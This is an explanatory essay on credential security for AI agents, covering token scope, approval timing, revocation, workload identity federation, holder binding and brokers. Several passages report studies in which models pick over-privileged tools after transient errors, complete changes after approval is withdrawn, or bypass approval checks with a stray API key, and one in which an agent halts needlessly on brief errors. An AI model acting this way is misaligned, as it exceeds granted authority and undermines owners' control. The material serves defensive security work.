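A credential issued for a specific task limits what an agent may do, but the agent can still use more authority than it needs within that limit. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent three ordinary tools and three much more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. For example, to change one employee's manager, the agent could use the personnel system or write directly to the company database and skip the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

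Yang and colleagues counted a scenario against an agent if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Failed attempts seem to cause much of the unnecessary use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it did so in 13 scenarios after one failed attempt and in 35 after two. General safety training didn't reliably help. In one small model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the share of scenarios in which the model chose an unnecessarily powerful tool rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

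Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. For one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the rate of over-privileged selection from 38.4% to 19.1%. But much of this drop was only a delay. The model tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, which the measure doesn't count after those errors. The share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

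Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege and retry at the same level raised that share to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool but often stopped after the errors and reported them, so it completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Stopping is safe, but an owner would not want the agent to do it every time a server is briefly busy.

Both studies measure which tools agents choose, not how they use credentials, and newer models may choose better. Still, an owner can't count on an agent to leave spare authority unused. Withholding permissions from the token is a firmer limit, because the service refuses any call that needs them, whichever tool the agent picks. But the owner has to recognise beforehand that the ordinary tools are enough.

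### When approval lapses before the action

An agent may do something its token's owner no longer wants, even if the token has exactly the right scope. An agent often spends several minutes preparing the work between reading an approval and acting on it. Suppose the release manager withdraws approval while an agent is preparing a software release. The software hasn't changed and the token is still valid, so the service publishes the release.

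*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security notices about since-fixed flaws of this general kind in three agent products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, and the rest concern Cursor and Claude Code. In 5 cases, something changed after the approval. For instance, someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did. One product displayed a command without its full arguments, and another carried out a file transfer on a different machine from the one approved. Making approvals expire sooner could help only with the 5, because the other 12 would have gone wrong even if the product had acted immediately after approval.

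Santos-Grueiro also tested how five models react when approval lapses. Each worked through 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as updating a record. Partway through, the owner withdrew approval or changed a fact it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task without valid approval.

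| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Anthropic's filters refused some of Fable's requests as possible hacking, so its totals are smaller.)

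The first column is partly unfair to the agents, because they could not see some of the changes. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary reading tools could have revealed the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those and Gemma in 13. The strongest models almost always obeyed a notice but were less consistent about checking for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in only 12.

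A notice can also arrive too late, so Santos-Grueiro argues that the service should check the approval when it makes the change permanent, which is called commit-time authorization. The service confirms that the approval is still in force, that it covers this exact change, and that the facts it depended on still hold. Where they apply, it also checks that earlier steps have finished and that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work. The checks and the change happen in one atomic step.

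A service must apply all its checks to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone edits the ticket, making it version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. A careless service might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval covers version 8. The first approval passes one check and the second passes the other, even though no valid approval covers the change to version 8.

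The check is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a single-use credential that the approval service issues for one exact change. The data service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires, so its lifetime limits how long a withdrawn approval can remain in effect.

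A reservation can be much shorter-lived than an access token because the program requests it only when the change is ready. In tests with 16 programs working at once on separate records, about 95% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit and all of them within one second.

In another test, agents fixed software bugs and published the result while the owner secretly withdrew permission to publish to production. Without a check at publication, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests every time. With the check, none of the 12 forbidden releases went through, and in 11 runs the agents published, as instructed, to a staging area they had separate approval to use.

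The service refuses unapproved changes by design, so the zeros are weak evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. The method fails if the owner forgets to list a relevant fact, or if the agent has another way to make the change. *AID-Guard* (2026), which ties each approval to one fixed request, therefore requires the owner to keep an inventory of every credential and connection that could produce a protected effect. A forgotten API key in an unrelated file, like the one at PocketOS, would bypass the approvals entirely.

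### Revoking work that an agent has handed on

An owner who finds that an agent has gone wrong will probably stop the program and revoke its token. If the agent has been running for hours, those steps can fail to stop a good deal of what it started. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) list what each obvious step fails to stop.

| What the owner does | What it stops | What can carry on |
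|---|---|---|
| Cancels the task | The task, if the cancellation takes effect in time | Work already under way, sub-agents, and messages already sent |
| Ends the agent's program | That program | Remote tasks, timers, queued jobs and other credentials |
| Revokes the agent's first token | New calls with that token | Tokens derived from it, and jobs that a service has already accepted |

In their example, an agent puts a job in a queue on another company's service and reserves something there, such as a payment. The owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program end. But the queue had already accepted the job, so a worker picks it up and completes the payment.

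The problem is worse when agents can pass tokens on without the issuer's knowledge. Some tokens let the holder add restrictions and hand over the narrower version offline. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved" because there is no clear way to tell every holder at once that a token has been revoked. It suggests giving these tokens use limits as well as expiry times.

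If the issuer records who received authority from whom, it can cancel everything below a compromised agent. *AgentKernel* does this in one step, and *xChk* (2026) describes a working system that revokes a deleted agent's sub-agents along with their API keys. This can cancel too much, because a sub-agent that prepares reports for both sales and finance should keep working for finance when sales withdraws its permission.

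*VERA* (2026) therefore revokes a single link between two agents and leaves an agent running if another valid chain of permission still leads to it. The reporting agent keeps running if only sales or only finance withdraws permission, but it must stop if both do. An issuer that works out each withdrawal separately and adds up the results would wrongly leave it running.

Zhu and Wang's method also deals with jobs already under way. First, the issuer retires the withdrawn permission so nobody can create new authority from it. Next, every service that could act under that permission adds a rule, called a fence, to refuse anything that relies on it. The services then account for each queued job and each message between them. Work that has another valid permission, such as the finance reports, must explicitly switch to it before continuing. The owner gets one of three answers: the old permission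 can cause no further actions, it still can, or the evidence is incomplete. A service that doesn't reply counts as incomplete, however long the owner waits.

Zhu and Wang tried this in 17 small cases on one machine, without any outside services. With cancellation alone, a job that was already scheduled went through in both cases. It also went through when the issuer retired the permission but the service had no fence. With both measures, the service refused it. These results show that the logic works, but the method depends on services that can list their pending jobs and put up a fence on request. If a service can do neither, the owner gets an incomplete answer.

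Short lifetimes solve part of the problem with a much simpler mechanism. If tokens last an hour and no derived token can outlast the one it came from, an owner who can't trace the chain can wait an hour and know that every token in it has expired. But if a queue checks tokens only when jobs arrive, a job accepted one minute before its token expires can still run hours later.

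## Where short-lived credentials come from

An agent that works around the clock on one-hour tokens needs at least 24 of them a day, too many for a person to log in for each one. The program that runs the agent could send the issuer a fixed password whenever a token expires, but a thief could then steal the password instead. Workload identity federation removes the password by using an identity the program already has. The cloud server or build system that runs the program signs a statement identifying it, and another service issues a short-lived access token in exchange for that statement.

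In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered workload identity federation as a replacement for the API keys that agents use to call their models. Anthropic opened it to all customers on 17 June, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), and continued to support API keys.

### Trading one token for another

Suppose a coding agent runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, and calls a model provider. An administrator first registers GitHub with the provider as a trusted issuer of identity tokens. The administrator then picks a service account, an account for a program instead of a person, and writes a trust rule listing what an identity token must contain for its holder to act as that account. OpenAI's API documentation calls this rule a "service account mapping", and Anthropic's calls it a "federation rule".

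Each time the agent runs, the exchange goes like this:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub writes the job's repository, branch and workflow file into the token, adds an expiry time, and signs it with GitHub's private key.
2. The agent's program sends the identity token to the provider and names the service account it wants to use.
3. The provider checks the signature against GitHub's public key. It also checks the issuer, the expiry time and the audience, a field that names the service the token is meant for.
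4. The provider compares the token's contents with the trust rule. If everything matches, it returns an access token for the service account.
5. The program sends the access token with every call, and repeats the exchange before the token expires.

The agent's owner never handles a secret. The settings the program needs, such as the identifiers of the rule and the service account, are useless to a thief without a matching identity token.

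A careless trust rule can undo much of this. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* advises matching the exact repository, branch and workflow file, and warns against trusting everything that one organisation owns. If a company with 200 repositories writes the broader rule, anyone who can change a workflow in any of them can get a token. OpenAI also warns against giving tokens to jobs triggered by pull requests from strangers' forks, because such a job may run an attacker's code and GitHub would still confirm its identity as it does for any other job.

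### Lifetimes and limits

An Anthropic administrator can set an access token's lifetime anywhere from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, though the setup wizard fills in 10 minutes. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the token lasts for the shorter of this setting and twice the time left on the identity token, with a minimum of one minute. By default, Anthropic also refuses any identity token issued for longer than an hour, according to its *WIF reference*, so even a rule set to 24 hours produces tokens that last at most two hours. An administrator who wants 24-hour tokens must also allow identity tokens that last at least 12 hours.

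Because of the doubling, an access token can keep working after the identity token it came from expires. If the identity token has 30 minutes left and the rule allows an hour, the access token lasts 30 minutes longer than the identity token. This margin, which Anthropic calls small, can be as long as the time the identity token had left.

According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, access tokens last at most one hour and expire no later than the identity token. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the *Codex federation rule reference* lets administrators set the token lifetime from one minute to one hour and suggests starting at 10 minutes.

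| Limit | Anthropic | OpenAI's API | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest access token | 24 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time it can outlast the identity token | As long again as the identity token had left | None | None |
| What an administrator can allow | Four broad scopes | Individual API permissions | Codex access only |

Moving from an API key to federation shortens a credential's life but doesn't necessarily limit what it can do. Anthropic's default scope gives the same access as an API key for that workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account). An administrator can choose a narrower scope that only runs models, which would stop a thief from reading files stored in the workspace. Anthropic's announcement describes "fine-grained scopes", but its reference documentation lists four and rules out anything finer, such as reading without writing. OpenAI offers more choice. For example,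 an administrator can let a token run models and read one type of stored data. But if the administrator leaves the permissions blank, the token can do whatever the service account can.

Both companies can make identity tokens single-use if the issuer gives each one a unique identifier. Anthropic does this by default, and Codex administrators can switch it on. A thief who copies a single-use token after the program has exchanged it cannot use it. If the thief exchanges it first, the program's own attempt fails, and Anthropic's log records the reuse. As with a stolen authorization code, this failure can reveal the theft if someone reads the log.

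When an administrator disables a federation rule at OpenAI, the company revokes the Codex access tokens already issued through it, although ordinary edits to a rule don't revoke tokens. At Anthropic, archiving a rule stops new exchanges immediately, but tokens already issued work until they expire, according to *Archive Federation Rule*.

### Refresh tokens and AWS credentials

Federation suits programs on servers, where a platform can confirm their identity. An agent on somebody's laptop usually has no such platform, so it relies on an older method, the OAuth refresh token. The user logs in once through a browser. The program keeps the refresh token and exchanges it for access tokens from then on. Anthropic's command-line login saves a refresh token in a file that only the user's account can read.

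Issuers that replace refresh tokens at every use can often detect the theft of one. Suppose an agent refreshes every hour, and a thief copies its current refresh token and uses it at once. Within the hour, the agent tries to refresh with the cancelled token, and the issuer revokes the thief's refresh token. If the access tokens are self-contained, the thief's last one can still work for up to an hour after that, giving the thief between one and two hours of access in total.

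That works when the thief copied the token once and has no further access. An attacker who can still read the agent's files can wait for each new refresh token and never present an old one, so the issuer sees a single chain of refreshes and raises no alarm. The attacker can also use the access tokens the agent fetches and leave the refresh token alone.

AWS has issued temporary credentials for much longer than either model provider. A program running on an AWS server can get temporary credentials for the server's assigned role from a local address. When a program explicitly requests a role, the credentials last one hour by default, and an administrator can allow anything from 15 minutes to 12 hours. AWS can also sign identity tokens for use with other services. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* describes how a program on AWS can exchange one of these tokens for an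 OpenAI access token, which lets it use the same identity for both services.

The local address answers any program that can reach it, including a thief's. hrbrmstr's decoy servers imitated this behaviour, and the thieves asked them for fresh credentials.

### What a thief can take instead

With federation, there is no API key to paste into a settings file, commit to a public repository or forget for five years. This would have prevented many of the leaks that GitGuardian and Truffle Security counted. But the ability to obtain tokens must still be held somewhere, and a thief can look for it there.

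On GitHub Actions, GitHub gives each job an internal web address and a request token, which any code in the job can use to get a signed identity token. A poisoned software package installed during the job can therefore request an identity token, exchange it for an access token, and repeat this for as long as it runs. Most of the machines that Shai-Hulud 2 searched were automated build servers, which are well suited to federation. With federation, such a search would have found fewer long-lived secrets, but the malicious code could still have obtained new tokens while it was running.

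Some setups only move the fixed secret elsewhere. In WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from a maker of login software, the agent logs in to its company's identity server with an ID and a secret, and the server then signs the identity token. authentik's *Integrate with Anthropic Workload Identity Federation*, for a rival product, tells users to keep similar login credentials in a secret store. A thief who copies one of these secrets can get identity tokens from anywhere that can reach the server. The company gains the ability to disable the agent in one place and log every request, but the secret can last as long as an API key.

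The power to edit trust rules is more dangerous than any one token. Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* describes how an automated job with administrator scope can register new issuers and create rules. A thief who held that job's token for one minute could register his own identity server and write a rule that trusts it. He could then sign his own identity tokens and exchange them for access tokens until somebody noticed the rule. A five-minute token that can create access keys poses the same problem. Anthropic limits the damage by letting automated jobs create only rules with ordinary developer or model-running scopes. A person must use Anthropic's web console to create any rule that grants administrator scope.

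| What the thief has | What it gives | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| A copied access token | That token's scope | When the token expires |
| A copied identity token, not yet exchanged | One access token, if identity tokens are single-use | When that access token expires |
| Control of the agent's machine | New tokens at will | When the owner removes the thief and the last token expires |
| The secret for a company's identity server | New tokens from another machine | When someone changes the secret and the last tokens expire |
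| A token that can edit trust rules | A rule that trusts the thief's own issuer | When someone deletes the rule and its tokens expire |
| The issuer's signing key | Tokens for every program the issuer vouches for | When services stop trusting the key and the last tokens expire |

The formula for the usable window applies only to the first row. In the last four rows, a thief can keep getting new tokens, so a token's lifetime matters only after the owner has stopped the thief from getting more.

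### When the signing key is stolen

A thief with an issuer's private signing key can write an identity token for any program, sign it, and pass every check a provider makes. The signing key most resembles the master key in parallel re-keying, which gives a thief every working key. Anthropic acknowledges that federation is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider".

A thief who steals the key used to issue tokens gains nothing by reconstructing old ones, because they have expired, whereas a stolen master encryption key can decrypt old recordings. But a token forged today can read last year's files if the service still stores them. Forward secrecy has no equivalent here unless the owner deletes the files.

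A thief who controls one machine gets less than one who steals either kind of key. The thief can get only the tokens that the machine's own trust rules allow, and only from the break-in onward.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens for email. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained the key. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert.

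Microsoft created the key in 2016 for signing in to consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a replacement contributed to a major outage. A separate flaw let the group use the consumer key to access business email. Expiry times on the forged tokens gave the victims little protection, since the group could sign new ones until Microsoft stopped trusting the key.

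A provider may keep accepting a key for some time after the issuer withdraws it. OpenAI keeps a downloaded copy of an issuer's public keys for 10 minutes, so a stolen private key could probably work for up to 10 minutes after the issuer removes the matching public key from its published list. For issuers that aren't reachable from the internet, administrators can upload the public keys by hand, and a withdrawn key then stays trusted until someone updates the upload.

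### Expiry in the middle of a task

Anthropic's software library renews a token two minutes before it expires. If the exchange fails, the library keeps using the old token and stops with an error only when 30 seconds remain. This gives the program a 90-second margin if the exchange service is down when renewal is due.

Suppose an outage lasts D seconds and begins at a random time, and the library keeps trying throughout the margin. A token with a lifetime of L seconds comes up for renewal every L − 120 seconds. The agent stops if the outage starts less than D − 90 seconds before a renewal, so the chance of that is

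(D − 90)/(L − 120)

up to a maximum of 1.

| Token lifetime | Chance that a 5-minute outage stops the agent | Chance that a 30-minute outage stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 44% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 49% |
| 24 hours | 0.2% | 2% |

An API key would keep working through any of these outages, as long as the model service was up. Federation adds two things that can fail: the platform that signs identity tokens and the service that exchanges them. The shorter the token's lifetime, the more often the agent depends on both. An eight-hour job takes 60 exchanges with 10-minute tokens and nine with one-hour tokens.

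The damage from a failed renewal depends on what the agent was doing. If an agent is copying 500 invoices from one system to another and its token expires after the 312th, the new system has an incomplete set. If the agent then restarts without checking, it may create 312 duplicates. GitGuardian lists partial writes and repeated actions among the main drawbacks of short-lived credentials. It suggests lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for agents working directly with a user, 15 to 60 minutes for background jobs, and one to six hours for some stages of longer work, with a separate narrow credential for each stage. These figures are rules of thumb, but splitting a long job this way limits both what a thief can reach and how much work one failed renewal can interrupt.

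The single-use check on identity tokens can also block legitimate programs. On many platforms, the program reads its identity token from a file that the platform updates. With a 10-minute access token, Anthropic's library renews every eight minutes, so the file must hold a new identity token at least that often. If it doesn't, the library presents the old one and Anthropic refuses it. A program that crashes and restarts can hit the same problem. Administrators can turn the check off, but that removes the protection for every rule that uses that issuer.

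Replacing a signing key can also interrupt service. If an issuer begins signing with a new key immediately, exchanges at Anthropic can fail for up to a minute while Anthropic downloads the new public key. Anthropic advises publishing the key at least 15 minutes before using it. An issuer can follow this advice for a planned replacement, but may prefer to accept the failures if its key has been stolen.

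### Keys that stay behind

Owners who worry about outages often keep an API key in reserve. GitGuardian accepts that some services support only API keys, and that some teams keep a longer-lived credential as a fallback because renewal is unreliable. It recommends giving each exception a named owner, a narrow scope and regular reviews.

A key can also survive a migration by accident. Anthropic's library looks for an API key in the program's settings before it tries federation, so a leftover key takes precedence. An administrator could set up the issuer, the service account and the rule, see every call succeed, and still be using the old key. Anthropic's instructions therefore include checking which credential the program is using, removing the key wherever it appears and then deleting it. The last step is easy to skip because the agent works whether or not the key is deleted, but until then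 anyone who copied the key can still use it.

Codex, by contrast, uses its federation settings, if present, ahead of any API key or saved login, and reports an incomplete setup as an error. This makes a forgotten key less likely to stay in use, though the key remains valid until someone revokes it.

OpenAI doesn't accept federated tokens for its Admin API, so programs that manage an organisation's members and settings must use an administrator's API key. An OpenAI customer can therefore give every ordinary agent a one-hour token and still have a fixed key for administration, where a leak would do the most damage. Anthropic accepts federated tokens for administration, which removes the need for that key but adds the risk that a thief will rewrite the trust rules.

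### What agent protocols require

Agents increasingly call other agents and tools through shared protocols. The designers of these protocols could require short token lifetimes, but as of November 2025 they mostly hadn't. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three protocols for communication between agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, did not enforce token expiry, and some tokens lasted for hours. CORAL, which handles payments between agents on a blockchain, issued tokens for 24 hours by default. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a Linux Foundation project, recommended short-lived tokens but left the choice to whoever set up the system.

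If a thief needs 8 minutes to start using a stolen credential, CORAL's default lifetime gives an expected usable window of 11.9 hours, 31 times that of a one-hour token. Louck and colleagues still rated CORAL's protections the best of the three, partly because it also uses one-time values to stop attackers from repeating a payment. They judged A2A from published research and ran tests only on CORAL and a version of ACP. In those tests, CORAL's public software failed to check callers properly at one of its gateways, and a credential's expiry date makes no difference if the server doesn't check the credential.

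The early A2A specification of May 2025 accepted API keys as well as OAuth tokens and left the process of obtaining them outside the protocol. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, points out that nothing in the usual OAuth process ties a token's authority to a task's purpose or to when the task ends. An agent given permission to make one payment might still have it after the payment has gone through.

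The July 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that issuers "should" issue short-lived access tokens, but doesn't specify a lifetime. "Should" allows an exception for a good reason. Issuers "must" replace refresh tokens at every use, but only for public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a user's laptop. The document also requires each tool server to reject tokens issued for a different server, and forbids it to pass a user's token on to another service. These two rules limit where a stolen token works, whatever its lifetime.

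The July edition also made it easier for agents to hold longer-lived credentials. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the designers clarified how programs can request refresh tokens because agents' tasks can be long and span several systems. Arcade, whose employee contributed the change, explains that access tokens might last 15 minutes, so an agent without a refresh token would soon have to send the user back to the login page. But the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change warns that an attacker could register a program just to obtain long-lived access, and it lets issuers apply extra checks before granting a refresh token.

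These rules apply only where a server uses the Model Context Protocol's authorization system, which is optional. Tool servers that run on the user's own machine usually don't use it. Under the protocol, they should take credentials from the environment instead, which often means an API key in a settings file, like the 24,008 secrets GitGuardian found in public.

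## Credentials that are useless when copied

An API key in a settings file works for anyone who copies it. An expiry time limits how long the copy works. Holder binding ties a credential to a private key that the caller must use on every call, so a copy is useless without that key. Engineers can also give the credential to a broker, a separate program that makes calls on the agent's behalf, so the agent can't leak it.

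### Signing every request

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the newer of the two standard forms of holder binding. It works like this:

1. The agent's program creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When the program asks the issuer for an access token, it attaches a proof, a short message that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
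3. The issuer checks the signature and ties the token to that public key, usually by writing a hash of the key (a short fingerprint) into the token.
4. For each call, the program signs a new proof. It covers the request's method (such as GET to read or POST to submit), the web address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the access token.
5. The service checks the signature, compares the proof with the request and the token, and confirms that the time is recent. It refuses the call if anything doesn't match.

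A thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it, even if it stays valid all day, because the thief can't sign the required proof. A dishonest service that receives the agent's token and proof can't use them elsewhere either, because the proof names that service's address.

A log that records whole requests is more dangerous because it holds the proof too. A thief can resend the proof to the same address for as long as the service considers it recent, which Fett and colleagues say should be seconds or minutes. The thieves in the CyberDesserts test needed 30 to 105 seconds, so the quickest might beat a one-minute limit if they could read the log immediately. The service can prevent this reuse by refusing any proof whose identifier it has already seen, but its servers then need a shared list, as they do for single-use tokens.

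The proof also leaves out the body of the request and anything after the question mark in the address. If a thief copies a proof for submitting a payment and the service doesn't check for reused proofs, the thief can send it with a different amount and recipient. Fett and colleagues left these parts out to keep the method simple. They rely on TLS, which protects requests in transit but not copies in a log.

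### Tying a token to a connection

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, use the encrypted connection as the proof. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. It sends a certificate containing its public key and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the connecting program does the same with its own certificate.

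The program asks for its access token over a mutual TLS connection, and the issuer ties the token to a hash of the program's certificate. When the program calls a service, it has to connect with the same certificate. The service hashes the certificate from the connection and refuses the call if the result doesn't match the hash tied to the token.

A thief who copies a credential tied to a certificate also needs the certificate's private key to open a connection the service will accept. Copying a whole request doesn't help, because the program makes a new signature each time it opens a connection, and that signature isn't part of the request. The certificate doesn't have to identify the program, so a program can make its own. The service only needs to check that the issuer saw the same certificate.

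Tying tokens to certificates is harder to set up than DPoP. The service has to request the certificate before it sees any token, so it must know in advance which callers will need one. Many companies decrypt traffic at a shared entry point, which then has to pass the certificate's details securely to the service behind it. Campbell and colleagues don't specify how to do this. When a program renews its certificate, every token tied to the old one stops working, and the program must fetch new ones.

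### When the private key is on the same machine

Both forms protect against a thief only if the thief has the token but not the private key. If a program saves the key in a file next to the token, a search like the one Shai-Hulud 2 ran can collect both. The thief can then make calls from anywhere until the token expires, and for much longer if they also have a refresh token tied to the same key. An agent that can run commands might also print the key file into its own conversation.

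The owner can instead keep the key in a security chip, or in protected software that signs on request but never releases the key. Malicious code on the machine then can't copy the key, but Fett and colleagues warn that it can still request signatures while the program is online and send them to the attacker's machine with the token. The attacker must therefore keep code running on the machine, whereas a copied bearer token can be used without further access to it.

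In DPoP, the program writes the time into each proof, so malicious code can request proofs dated in the future. If a token has 50 minutes left and the service accepts proofs up to a minute old, 50 proofs dated a minute apart let the attacker keep calling one address until the token expires, even if the owner removes the code immediately. The attacker can't prepare proofs for the next access token, because each must include that token's hash, and the token doesn't exist yet.

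The token's lifetime therefore still matters. Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived tokens unless the service uses nonces, which are unpredictable values that the service hands out and the program must include in its proofs. Once the service stops accepting a nonce, proofs prepared with it are useless. Nonces also work against insiders, such as the bank employee in one of Fett and colleagues' examples who prepares proofs on an office computer to use on another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls.

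The issuer also needs to tie the token to the right key, and in DPoP it accepts whichever public key comes with the request. A poisoned package on a build server could request an identity token, as any code in the job can, and use its own key pair to exchange it for an access token bound to the thief's key. For browser logins, Fett and colleagues describe a way for the program to name its public key when the login begins, so that the issuer refuses to exchange the authorization code if the request uses a different key.

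### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Holder binding works only if the issuer and the service both support it, but a broker can use an ordinary API key because the service receives an ordinary call. The agent writes its request with a placeholder where the key would go. The broker swaps in the real key, makes the call and returns the response. Anyone who copies the agent's conversation, logs or files gets only the placeholder.

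A simple broker adds the credential to every request it receives. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can therefore do everything the credential permits by sending requests through the broker, though only while they can reach it. To prevent this, the broker needs a way to filter requests.

He and Yu's broker marks each approval as used before it acts. It also checks that the request matches the approved operation, target and exact settings, then that nobody has revoked the approval and that the system hasn't changed since it was granted. In their example, an agent gets approval to open a firewall port for a new service, but someone shuts down that part of the network before the agent acts, so the broker refuses. If every check passes, the broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to that change and uses it itself. He and Yu tested a prototype on AWS and on Kubernetes, a system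 for running software across many machines. The protection works only if the cloud services refuse changes from every identity except the broker's. If the agent finds another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did, it can bypass the broker.

### One approval for one operation

He and Yu's broker relies on a separate system to approve changes, whereas in *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) the user approves them. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol involves the agent, the user, and a custodian, which is a broker that stores the user's secrets in encrypted form. The protocol is meant to let the agent trigger an operation the user has approved without gaining the power to trigger others.

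For example, an agent might want to publish release notes on GitHub:

1. The agent writes the request with a placeholder for the GitHub token. The request becomes a fixed description that lists the operation, the target, the relevant details, a hash of the text, an expiry time and the number of times the operation may run.
2. The custodian generates a random value that works once and lasts a few minutes, and sends it to the user's phone with the description.
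3. The phone displays the operation. To approve it, the user confirms with a passkey, a private key that the phone or a separate security device holds and never releases. The passkey signs the description and the random value together.
4. In the same step, the passkey produces a secret from which the phone derives an unlocking key. The phone sends the approval and the unlocking key to the custodian over a channel that the agent can't read.
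5. The custodian marks the random value as used and checks the signature. It then decrypts the GitHub token, makes the call and returns the result to the agent.

The signature covers a single number,

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where o is the description, r is the random value, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The label is fixed text that stops anyone from using the signature for another purpose. If an attacker changes the repository's name after the user approves, H(o) changes, so β changes too and the signature no longer matches. If the attacker resends the whole approval unchanged, the custodian refuses it because r has already been used.

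The custodian can't open its own store without the unlocking key, so a thief who copies its disk gets only encrypted data. But the custodian decrypts the entire store to reach one secret, and malicious code running inside it at that moment could copy all the user's secrets. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian on hardware that protects programs' memory.

If an agent makes 300 calls in a task and each approval takes five seconds, the user spends 25 minutes approving them. SUDP lets the user sign a list of operations at once, or issue a standing grant that covers any number of uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk work such as reading an inbox, and for calls to the model provider. A standing grant still hides the secret, but an attacker who controls the agent can use the grant as often as the agent can, and can read the whole inbox if the grant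 covers it.

### How well SUDP has been tested

Most of the evidence for SUDP is mathematical. Yu and colleagues defined seven security properties, including that every operation has the user's approval and that taking over the agent doesn't reveal a secret. They proved that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of the six, that a secret stolen in one period is useless in the next, also requires the owner to keep replacing secrets at the service. The seventh, protection of the custodian's memory, depends on the special hardware.

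The proofs assume that the description includes every detail that affects what the call can do, that the phone displays it faithfully, and that the agent can't add anything after the user approves. A developer has to make sure these assumptions hold for each service, which may be harder than the cryptography. Yu and colleagues wrote the proofs by hand and left computer verification for future work.

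Yu and colleagues also timed a working version on one machine. A direct call took 0.45 milliseconds on average, and a call through the custodian took 1.21. Software stood in for the passkey, so these figures leave out the time a user needs to read and approve a request, which would be far longer. They didn't run simulated attacks or study whether people approve the right requests, and they list the burden of approval as an open question.

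In Xu and colleagues' tests, SUDP stopped unauthorised actions but not repeated requests. With a real user, each repeat would bring up another prompt, which an attentive user could refuse.

Yu and colleagues compared SUDP with ten alternatives, including several brokers. The brokers kept secrets away from the agent to varying degrees, but none tied the user's approval to one exact operation. Yu and colleagues rated SUDP best, but they chose the criteria themselves.

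### When an agent acts for someone else

SUDP will carry out a harmful operation if the user approves it, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. More generally, keeping a credential secret doesn't help when the attacker persuades its legitimate holder to use it. Programmers call this the confused deputy problem.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

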